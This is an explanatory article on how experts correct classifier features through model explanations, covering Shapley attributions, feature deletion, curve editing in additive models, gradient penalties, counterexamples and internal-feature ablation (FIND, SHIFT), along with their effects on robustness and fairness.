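# Expert correction of classifier features through model explanations: effects on robustness and fairness

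## The correction loop and the terms needed to judge it

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as an email to a folder or a loan applicant to "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm works out the rule from past cases with recorded categories. The rule's inputs are called features, and they can be things like a word, a blood pressure reading or a count of past inspections. The algorithm picks up whatever predicts the category in the past cases, so the classifier sometimes relies on features that make no sense to an expert in the subject.

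In expert correction, someone who knows the subject, such as a doctor or a fraud inspector, studies an explanation of what the classifier relies on, removes or changes the features that look wrong, and has the model retrained. Whether the new model is better than the old one depends partly on how well the explanation describes the model and partly on what the algorithm does once a feature is gone. It also depends on what "better" means, since a model can become more accurate in one place and less accurate in another, or improve for one group and worsen for another.

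### An email example

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, trained classifiers to sort 122 emails from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. The features were the senders and the distinct words in the subject lines and bodies. One algorithm, which writes its classifier as a list of if-then rules, produced the rule that any message from Toni Graham belongs in Resume. Graham wrote to the mailbox's owner about job postings, so the rule made sense, and one participant in the study called it "a really good filter".

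The rule works only while Graham keeps the same job. If he moved to another department and began writing about travel expenses, the rule would file those messages under Resume too. The sender would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label (the recorded category) in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A mention of a vacancy is closer to a causal feature, one believed to influence the outcome, because the owner files messages under Resume based on their topic. Graham's move would be an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on.

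The builder of such a classifier divides the labelled messages into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training set. The builder uses the development set during the loop to check whether the latest change helped, and leaves the test set untouched until after the last correction. The separate test set is necessary because repeated checking makes the development score unreliable. An expert who tries twenty changes and keeps those that raise the development score will keep some that raised it by luck. *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes a correction loop on a model for finding electricity theft, with 80% of the labelled cases used for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

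Neither held-out set will expose the Graham rule if it comes from the same months of the same mailbox, since Graham writes about vacancies there as well. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the same problem with watermarks in images. A model that relies on the watermarks scores well until it is tested on images without them, and standard evaluation does not easily reveal the fault. This is the main reason to look at explanations, and also the reason to use a shifted test set, which comes from a different source, place or period than the training data.

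### The five steps

The repeated cycle of training, explaining, inspecting, changing and retraining is the correction loop. In the email case it would run as follows.

1. The algorithm trains a classifier on the training set. The expert sees at most a score, such as the 75% accuracy of the rule-based classifier in the Enron study.
2. A second program computes an explanation. The expert sees either the features behind one prediction (why this message went to this folder) or a summary of the whole model (which words and senders count most for each folder).
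3. The expert inspects the explanation with the message beside it and compares it with what they know. Graham's name at the top of the list for Resume is the kind of thing that should catch the eye.
4. The expert removes a feature, adds one that the algorithm never had, or recodes one, for instance by replacing each sender's name with the sender's department. At this point they see the list of features but no effect yet.
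5. The algorithm trains a new classifier on the altered data. The expert sees a new development score and a new explanation, and decides whether to go round again.

At the fifth step, the retrained classifier may behave almost exactly as before, even though the expert has deleted the sender feature. Graham signs messages by name, and every word in the body is a feature, so the words "Toni" and "Graham" remain. Each is a proxy, a feature that carries much of another feature's information and can replace it after removal.

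*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of such loops for text, describes the same process in three steps (explain, give feedback, update) and separates two human roles. A model developer trains the model and organises the process, while a feedback provider reads the explanations and responds. One person can do both, but a developer who works on medical records will usually need a doctor to give feedback. The distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because the feedback providers in many experiments were students or paid online workers without relevant expertise.

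### Attributions and the Shapley value

Most explanations in these loops are attributions, which give each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so weight times value is a reasonable attribution. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees combine features in too many ways for anyone to read contributions from their parameters, so the usual choice for these models is the Shapley value, from game theory.

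Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find the fair share of employee $i$, take every possible group $S$ of the other employees, note how much the profit $v$ rises when $i$ joins that group, and average these rises with suitable weights:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

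Here $D$ is the set of all employees and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the Shapley value is what $i$ adds, averaged over all orders. For a classifier, the employees become features and the profit becomes the model's prediction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) unified several existing attribution methods under this formula and named the result SHAP, now a widely used software package. They proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions, one of which is that the scores plus the model's baseline output equal the prediction.

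An invented case has two features, whether the message comes from Graham and whether it contains the word "posting". The model's predicted probability of Resume is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with either one alone and 0.34 with both. The first feature added therefore raises the probability by 0.20, and the second by 0.04. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its score is the average, (0.20 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.12. The two scores sum to 0.24, the total increase from 0.10 to 0.34.

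An expert might wrongly conclude that removing the sender would lower the prediction by 0.12. The meaning of the 0.30 prediction without the sender depends on how the method defines an "absent" feature. One version, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley regression values, retrains the model on every subset of features, so 0.30 is the output of a model that never had the sender feature. Removing the sender then lowers the prediction from 0.34 to 0.30, a drop of 0.04. The more common versions keep the original model and fill in the missing feature with substitute values. Then 0.30 is the original model's output with the sender's value replaced, and a retrained model could put more weight on "posting" and reach, say, 0.33. A change in one prediction also does not necessarily reduce accuracy. If the program files a message under Resume only when the probability passes 0.5, then 0.30, 0.33 and 0.34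 all lead to the same decision.

The choice of substitute values also affects the scores. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and they replace missing values with zero. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, although the model and the man are the same. Averaging over substitute values from the data avoids this arbitrary zero, but some forms of averaging spread attribution across correlated features, including features the model does not use directly.

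### Measures of robustness and fairness

Robustness here means accuracy on a shifted test set. Suppose the classifier with the sender feature sorts 90% of last year's held-out messages correctly and 70% of this year's, after Graham's move. Without the feature, it sorts 86% and 80% correctly. The correction lowers ordinary accuracy by four points and raises robustness by ten, but someone who looked only at last year's messages would have reversed it.

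Fairness needs several measures, all of which compare groups. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment or people contest it. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. Demographic parity holds when the model gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as an alternative. With $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, $Y$ for the true outcome and $A$ for the group, it requires

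$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\} \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

For loans, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups (equal true positive rates), and so do people who would default (equal false positive rates).

An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. Two groups each contain 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay in group A and 20 in group B. Three models differ only in how they treat group B.

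| | Approved, A / B | Repayers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B | Accuracy, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 / 18 | 80% / 50% | 20% / 10% | 80% / 82% |
| Model 2 | 50 / 32 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% |
| Model 3 | 50 / 50 | 80% / 90% | 20% / 40% | 80% / 66% |

Model 2 satisfies equalized odds, but its approval rates differ by 18 points between groups. Model 3 achieves demographic parity by approving many more people in group B who will default, which violates equalized odds and lowers worst-group accuracy from 80% to 66%. Model 1 satisfies neither criterion but has the highest overall accuracy.

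The conflict comes from the different repayment rates, and better prediction would not remove it. A perfect model would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. Demographic parity rules this model out, as Hardt and colleagues point out, while equalized odds allows it. When outcomes differ between groups, however, the most accurate achievable model generally has unequal error rates, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*, and forcing them to be equal makes the model worse for some group than it could be. The chapter's response is that unequal error rates show who is harmed by mistakes.

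A correction can also improve robustness while making fairness worse. For example, a shifted test set might contain 90 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, and the model might use a feature that is misleading for A but informative for B. Removing the feature raises the number of correct decisions from 72 to 81 in A and lowers it from 8 to 5 in B. Overall accuracy on the shifted set rises from 80% to 86%, but worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. A claim that a correction "improved the model" therefore means little without the measure and data used.

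### What people suggest when they see an explanation

Stumpf and colleagues gave 13 students without a background in computer science printed emails with the program's explanations, and let them write or say whatever they thought would improve the sorting. The students made 331 suggestions. About 53% asked the program to use different features, by adding or dropping words; 12% concerned the weight of a feature, 10% how the program extracted features from the text, and 5% combinations of features. Most of the rest would have required a different learning algorithm or information from outside the message, such as the fact that the sender chaired the company. The researchers judged that existing methods could incorporate about half of the suggestions.

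The students disagreed with the program's choice of folder in 28% of cases. By the mailbox owner's standard, they were right in 22% of all cases and wrong in 6%. The study collected the students' suggestions but did not retrain a classifier on them, so it did not measure how much they help.

An expert's remark also has to be turned into a technical change, and more than one change is usually possible. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) classifies the possibilities by type of feedback and type of update. Feedback is either domain-level, a general statement about how the model should work, or observation-level, a judgement on particular cases. Training searches a space of permitted parameters for the setting that minimises a loss (a penalty for errors) over a dataset, so an update can change the dataset, the loss or the parameter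 space. Adding or removing a feature counts as a change to the parameter space because it changes the set of weights to fit.

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts reoffending and says that a certain factor usually matters little. The developer could generate data in which the factor has no correlation with the outcome, add a term to the loss that penalises the model for responding to the factor, or delete the factor, which is the bluntest option. The lawyer's comment does not establish which of these is right, so any "expert correction" depends partly on the developer's judgement. They also observe that researchers had seldom tried the methods in their taxonomy with non-technical experts.

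### Where the idea came from

Feedback on features began as a way to save labour. By the mid-2000s, researchers who had few labelled documents used active learning, in which the program asks a person to label the documents it is least sure about. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had people judge words as well. Most participants claimed little knowledge of the topics, but they picked out on average 65% of the 20 most predictive words, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. Judging a word took about 3 seconds and labelling a document about 14. The researchers then used these judgements in simulated training runs. They multiplied the marked features by ten but kept the others, because they expected people to make mistakes and did not want to delete anything useful. One participant, for example, had passed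 over "ct", a strong sign of a report on company earnings, without realising that it stood for cents. With seven labelled documents on Hurricane Mitch, the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with coverage, rose from 0.04 to 0.60. Across ten other news topics the average gain was smaller, from 0.09 to 0.24.

Those participants judged words without seeing what the classifier did with them. The Enron study added explanations a year later, and by 2015 Kulesza and colleagues had built EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed users the weight of each word and let them change it directly. Teso and colleagues describe its approach, explanatory debugging, as the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning. By then the aim had shifted from reducing the labeling work to repairing the classifier's faults. But the evidence from the following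 years was narrow. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni selected in 2021, most dealt with sorting short texts, five used the same collection of newsgroup posts, which is well known for its misleading cues, and only two tested pre-trained language models.

### Three views and four questions

Some people argue that experts should correct a classifier's features because training data cannot show that a pattern will fail next year or in another hospital, while a person who knows the subject often can. Supporters can cite a 2016 test by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which online workers read explanations of ten predictions and marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

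The opposing view is that features should be selected from the data, not by experts. Raghavan and colleagues themselves noted that, given enough labelled cases, most good algorithms can tell relevant features from irrelevant ones, and human selection adds little. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that human correction can also do harm through "local decision pitfalls", where repairs that each improve a single prediction together make the model worse. On this view, over-correction is a constant danger, because a change can fit the model to the expert's beliefs while making it less accurate or less fair.

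Others propose that experts identify the fault and an algorithm repair it, because people are better at finding faults than at fixing them. The studies in the same survey found that people focus on the few features that most contradict their expectations, and that lay people in particular are poor at adjusting weights. Someone may be right that Graham's name should not determine how a message is classified, but not know what should replace it.

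Four questions divide these views:

- Does an explanation show which features the model depends on? If not, the expert may correct a fault that the model does not have, and both the first view and the third lose their starting point.
- When does removing a feature help under changed conditions? The case for expert correction needs removal to improve accuracy on shifted data by more than the lost information costs.
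- Does removing a feature make a classifier fairer? Proxies may undo the removal, and the answer can differ between worst-group accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds.
- How do experts' own assumptions enter the model, and what check would catch them? An expert who deletes a valid feature because it looks odd goes through the same five steps as one who deletes a spurious one.

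## How an expert's objection becomes a changed model

Developers can act on an expert's objection by changing the data, the loss or the model itself, and the techniques differ in what they guarantee.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model gave people with asthma a lower risk than others, probably because hospitals had treated them earlier and more intensively. A hospital that used these scores to decide whom to admit could deny people with asthma the care that had kept the earlier patients alive. A doctor who sees this will object that the model should not rely on asthma. The model's accuracy on held-out patients from the same hospitals will not support this objection, because asthma is associated with survival among them too.

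### Deleting the feature

The simplest response is to remove the asthma column from the data and retrain the model. This guarantees only that the new model cannot use that column, because the algorithm can shift the weight to a proxy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 5% of them die, compared with 11% of the others. Ninety of the patients with asthma and ten of the others have an inhaler prescription, which does not itself affect survival. A model without the asthma column can still learn that 5.6% of patients with a prescription die, compared with 10.9% of those without one, so the unwanted gap shrinks only from 6 percentage points to 5.3.

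The method requires retraining. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours so that a neural network could predict the label from either. The network classified 92% of test cases correctly. When the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test data without retraining the network, accuracy fell to 81%, although all the tumour measurements remained.

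Deletion can work well when the remaining proxies are weak. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a test on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could tell the professions apart by gender alone. The classifier took its input from a small language model, Pythia-70M. Its accuracy was little more than 60% on a balanced test set, which also contained female professors and male nurses. After pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the training texts, a new classifier reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst of the four groups. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93%. First names stayed in the texts but evidently did little damage. Accuracy was lower, at 86.5%, when the classifier used a later layer of the language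 model.

Deleting features is common in practice. Online workers corrected a classifier this way in the 2016 test by Ribeiro and colleagues, and some of the seven data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed do the same. One of them removed features after domain experts found their effects implausible. Another works at a company where a legal compliance team inspects the model and decides which features it may use.

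### Adding or recoding a feature

Deleting a feature discards any useful information it carried. An expert may be able to replace it with a more relevant form instead. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. A breathing rate of 40 per minute is normal in a newborn but alarming in a ten-year-old, so the model uses the difference between the measured rate and the normal rate for the child's age. It treats heart rate and blood pressure the same way.

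A ratio can serve the same purpose. Doctors sometimes divide heart rate by systolic blood pressure to detect shock, because a fast pulse is more worrying when the pressure is low. A model that only weights each measurement separately cannot represent this interaction.

For the asthma objection, the developer could add the time between first symptoms and treatment, so that the algorithm can attribute the better survival to early treatment. The hospital would have to know this value when it makes the decision. The algorithm could still use asthma as well, because recoding changes what a model can express without guaranteeing what it will rely on.

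*Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge* (Roe, Jawa and colleagues, 2020) combined selection and recoding in models that predict death among intensive-care patients with severe asthma. A program listed sequences of a laboratory result, a treatment and a second laboratory result, and ranked them by how informative they were about who died. Clinical experts then picked the sequences that made sense for asthma, and the models kept only the laboratory tests in those sequences. In one version, the researchers also set laboratory values to zero for every hour without a relevant treatment.

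The experts' selection simplified the models and changed their performance little, while the recoded versions appeared to do somewhat better than the baseline. The experts rejected many of the sequences at the top of the statistical ranking, so the ranking could not replace their judgment. However, all the patients came from one hospital, and any gain from dropping implausible features should appear mainly in data from other places or periods.

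Language models have since made it much easier to try out new features. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) introduces HACHI, a system in which an AI agent reads clinical notes, proposes yes/no questions as features and keeps those that predict best in a linear model. A team of experts reviews the result and changes the agent's instructions before the next round. In one case study, the team used HACHI to predict brain injury in children seen at one of two emergency departments after a blow to the head. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen child with the injury above a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

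The first model had an AUC of 0.92, but the team objected to two of its five features. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score for consciousness. That mention reflected how staff write notes more than the child's condition. The other was a brain bleed, which doctors usually know about only after a scan. Many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. The team had the agent phrase every question so that it was about the patient rather than the note, and removed children with earlier scan results from the data.

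The AUC then fell to 0.90, but the earlier score had depended on information that a doctor would not have had in time. In the second model, a normal coma score increased the predicted risk, so for the third round the team required the direction of each effect to match medical expectations supplied by a language model. For the fourth, the team gave the two departments equal weight in training, and the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.80 in the department where the model had performed worse.

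The final model reached 0.91 overall, against 0.88 for a model built from a list of risk factors that was never revised. The two departments' scores had prompted the last change, so they were partly development results, and a test set from a third hospital would be better evidence. The study does show that an objection to a feature can reveal a wider problem in the data. Deleting only the brain-bleed question would have left in the transferred children, along with any other trace of their diagnosis.

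### Editing the curve of an additive model

A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a yes/no outcome, the left-hand side is its log-odds, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The curve $f_j$ gives the contribution of every value of feature $j$, so an expert can see the feature's effect and change it by redrawing the curve. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool for making these edits in a web browser.

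The pneumonia model is a GAM, and the researchers, working with a physician, used the tool to remove the effect of having asthma. In an invented example, asthma contributes −0.3 to the log-odds of a patient whose total is −2.0, a risk of 12%. Setting that contribution to zero raises the total to −1.7 and the risk to 15%. The edit does not retrain the model, so all other curves stay the same. An inhaler prescription therefore cannot take over the weight of asthma, as it could if the feature were deleted and the model retrained, but it keeps any effect it already had. Some GAMs also contain terms for pairs of features, and the expert would have to edit those that include asthma.

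Curve editing lets an expert reshape a feature's effect as well as remove it. The sepsis model, trained on data from 26,564 children, showed a peak in risk at a temperature of 96°F and a dip between 103 and 104°F. The physician knew of no reason for the peak. The dip may have appeared because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before they treat for sepsis. The team drew a straight line across the peak and levelled the dip.

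For breathing rates above normal, the team used the tool's isotonic regression to replace the curve with the closest one that never falls. A straight line would have been simpler but would have erased a plateau that fits children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast and seldom need treatment for sepsis. The physician's general argument was about safety: "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

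GAM Changer also displays how an edit changes the model's accuracy and which patients it affects. The pneumonia model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people thirty years younger, so the team raised their risk to the level of patients slightly younger than 100. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Among the 28 affected patients, the model wrongly predicted death for two more than before, and the tool showed that women were overrepresented among these 28 patients. These figures, from a sample of 5,000 patients in the training data, measure how far the edit departs from the recorded outcomes but don't show whether it would lead to better care.

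Wang and colleagues evaluated the tool with seven data scientists, who edited a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. All of them enjoyed using it, but they disagreed about what to edit. The model gave borrowers with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than borrowers with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, and one explained that a model should not punish people for having no debt. Another participant preferred retraining, which they considered more "objective", and one warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The model will follow the edited curve even if the expert was wrong.

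### Penalising reliance

A neural network has no separate curve for each feature, so Ross and colleagues put the objection into the loss that training minimises:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

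Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability that case $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term contains the objection. The expert sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if feature $d$ should not matter in case $n$. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature, and $\lambda_1$ sets how heavily a strong response is penalized.

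A simple model with two classes shows why the penalty discourages use of a feature without ending it. If asthma has the weight $w$ and the predicted risk is $p$, the derivative is $w(1-2p)$. For a patient with a 10% risk, squaring this derivative gives a penalty of $0.41\lambda_1$ at a weight of −0.8 and $0.10\lambda_1$ at a weight of −0.4. Halving the weight removes three quarters of the penalty, and each further cut of the same size removes less. Because using asthma still lowers the label loss, training will usually settle on a small weight rather than zero. The penalty is also zero when the predicted risk is exactly 50%, whatever the weight.

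Ross and colleagues preferred mildly penalizing a model's use of marked features to removing those features, because people's marks can be wrong. Marks can also differ from case to case, which is useful for images because the same pixel may show the object in one picture and the background in another.

Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that reached 96% on the ordinary test set reached only 55% on this one, although its accuracy on the training images was 99.6%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, accuracy returned to the ordinary level. Because they had added the squares themselves, their marks were perfect and complete, unlike most experts'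 marks.

The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to set. Developers normally choose such numbers by accuracy on a development set, but if that set contains the same false clue as the training data, a model that uses the clue scores higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the network fails to learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

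The penalty can also be used when no expert has marked any features. The program trains one network, marks the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, trains a second network with the penalty applied to those features, and so on. An expert can then choose among networks that are similarly accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached ordinary accuracy.

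Even a gradient of zero guarantees only that very small changes to a feature don't affect the output for the training cases. A nonlinear model may still respond when asthma changes from "no" to "yes", or when a patient is unlike those in the training data. The penalty also doesn't apply to proxies that nobody marked.

### Whether forbidding wrong reasons teaches right ones

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising a model for using the wrong reasons does not necessarily lead it to the right ones. A network penalised for relying on a grey square can rely on another accidental pattern instead, and the expert would have to foresee every such pattern. They also argue that the explanation used in the penalty may describe the model inaccurately, and that the penalty and the label loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so that training stalls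 or ends in a poor compromise.

The tests used small datasets: drawings of triangles that point up or down, drawings of foxes and cats that differ in head shape, and photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. With 50 drawings of foxes and cats, networks trained on the same labels agreed with one another on only 56% of predictions, so the labels did little to determine which rule each network learned.

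The gradient penalty had mixed results in Tao and Shokri's experiments, although they write that it rarely does better than training on labels alone. Across nine comparisons with classes of equal size, the penalty gave a higher average accuracy in four and a lower one in five. It raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.9% with 60 bird photographs and lowered it from 72.6% to 64.9% with 50 triangles. Individual training runs varied by more than these differences, so the results give little reason to expect the penalty to raise or lower accuracy on small datasets.

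In their alternative, the expert marks a part of the image that is enough to justify the label, such as the beak. Training then alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. The second hides everything outside the marked part, records the network's internal representation of what is left, and adjusts one added layer so that the full image produces a similar representation. With 60 bird photographs, this raised accuracy to 86.0%. When the researchers planted coloured squares in the training photographs as false clues, the method reached 87.8% on clean photographs, against 73.3% for the gradient penalty and 69.8% for labels alone.

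The objection is strongest when data are scarce. The digit experiment had tens of thousands of training images and a single false clue, so once the penalty discouraged the model from using the squares, the digit itself was the best remaining rule. With 50 images, many other accidental rules would remain available. But the alternative demands more of the expert, who has to know a sufficient reason for the label. A bird-watcher can point to the beak, but no doctor could mark a few entries in a patient's record that are enough to tell whether the patient will die of pneumonia. A doctor can still say with some confidence that asthma should not count in the patient's favour.

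### Adding counterexamples

An expert's objection can also change the model through its training data. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Teso and Kersting proposed CAIPI, a method that works with any classifier and any method of explaining individual predictions.

1. The program picks an unlabelled case, predicts its label and shows the person the features behind the prediction.
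2. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it.
3. If the label is right but the explanation contains an irrelevant feature, the person marks that feature.
4. For each marked feature, the program adds a few copies of the case to the training data. The copies have a random or substituted value for the feature and keep the label.
5. The algorithm trains again, and the program picks the next case.

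If the model correctly predicts that a patient with asthma will survive, the copies of that patient's record would have a different asthma entry but the same outcome. An algorithm trained on these copies would learn that asthma makes no difference, but it could not learn from them that asthma raises the risk, which many doctors would think is closer to the truth. An inhaler prescription is the same in every copy, so the model can still use it as a proxy for asthma unless the expert marks it too.

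The strength of the correction depends on the number of copies. If every training case gets $c$ copies in which the feature takes a random value from its usual range, only one row in $1 + c$ keeps the original link between feature and label, and the covariance between the two falls to $1/(1+c)$ of its original size. One copy cuts it to a half and five cut it to a sixth, but it never reaches zero. Even so, a rule based on the feature now fails on many of the rows, while a rule based on relevant features still fits them all.

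Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with the same kind of grey squares that Ross and colleagues had used. A network without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. One copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and five copies raised it to 86%. The gradient penalty did about as well, at 85%, but the copies have the advantage of needing no access to the inside of the model.

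In another experiment, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the corrections were meant to steer the classifier towards one of them. This worked for a linear classifier that favours few non-zero weights, but the corrections had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many features. The effect of the same feedback can therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

A program supplied all the corrections in these tests, and they were correct and complete. The only people involved were 17 students, who watched a simulated classifier learn but did not correct it. When its explanations came to match the right rule, 65% of the students believed it had learned that rule. When the explanations did not, 12% believed so, although the predictions were the same. The students took the explanations into account, but the study did not test how well people would choose the features to mark.

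### Switching off internal features

A neural network turns its inputs into internal features, numbers that respond to patterns such as a group of related phrases, and computes its answer from those. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people object to these internal features directly. Their text classifiers had 30 each. For every one, the program collected the phrases in the training texts that activated it most and displayed them as a word cloud. Ten online workers, who were not experts, said which class the phrases belonged to. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the internal feature, the researchers switched it off. In the last layer this means

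$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ contains the 30 internal features, $\mathbf{W}$ their weights for each class, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant for each class and $\mathbf{p}$ the predicted probabilities. The mask $\mathbf{Q}$ multiplies each weight by 1 or, for a feature that is off, by 0. The researchers then retrained the last layer and left the rest of the network as it was. A feature that is off stays off, but the remaining ones may contain some of the same information.

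In one test, a classifier trained on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism used people's names as signs of atheism. The researchers switched off about 14 of its 30 internal features based on answers from the workers, who were lay people. The F1 score, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a shifted test set of web pages about religion.

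The results on gender bias were less consistent. For classifiers that sort biographies into surgeons and nurses, the workers' choices roughly halved the differences between men and women in false negative rates, from 0.338 to 0.149, and reduced those in false positive rates from 0.250 to 0.163. For classifiers that detect abusive language, the workers' choices made gender bias worse. Many internal features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because the abuse was relevant. One annotator then went through the word clouds again and switched off every feature that involved gender, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 on the original dataset by 4 percentage points.

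An internal feature that responds to "she supervises nursing students" poses the same problem. Keeping it preserves the bias, and switching it off loses the evidence about the profession. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, try to separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations $\mathbf{x}$, the list of numbers at one point in its computation, as a sum:

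$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength with which it is present, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the remaining error. Training favors a small error and few non-zero strengths. The autoencoder has 64 times as many directions as $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers, so it can have a separate direction for each pattern and use only a handful for any one text. For the phrase about nursing students, one direction might stand for "female" and another for "nursing". Setting the strength of the "female" direction to zero would then leave the "nursing" direction unchanged.

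Marks and colleagues call their correction procedure SHIFT. It has four steps.

1. The program estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, by approximating what would happen if its strength were zero, and lists the most important ones.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each listed feature most and at the words it promotes, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
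3. The program sets the strength of every irrelevant feature to zero.
4. If necessary, the classifier trains again on the same data with those features still off.

They tried it on Bias in Bios with the training set of male professors and female nurses. The first step listed 67 internal features. The researchers judged the features themselves and found 55 irrelevant, mostly because they had to do with gender. The table gives the results on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer distinguishes men from women.

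| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 internal features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

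Selecting features by human judgment worked as well overall as selecting them by gender labels, and better for the worst group. Individual neurons, the network's own units, could not replace the features because the researchers could not interpret them well enough to judge them, and even selecting neurons by labels left much of the bias in place.

SHIFT guarantees only that the chosen directions are absent where the program removed them. Information about gender can remain in the error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, or in internal features that the first step did not list. Because gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training data, retraining could even make this worse, though it did not in this test.

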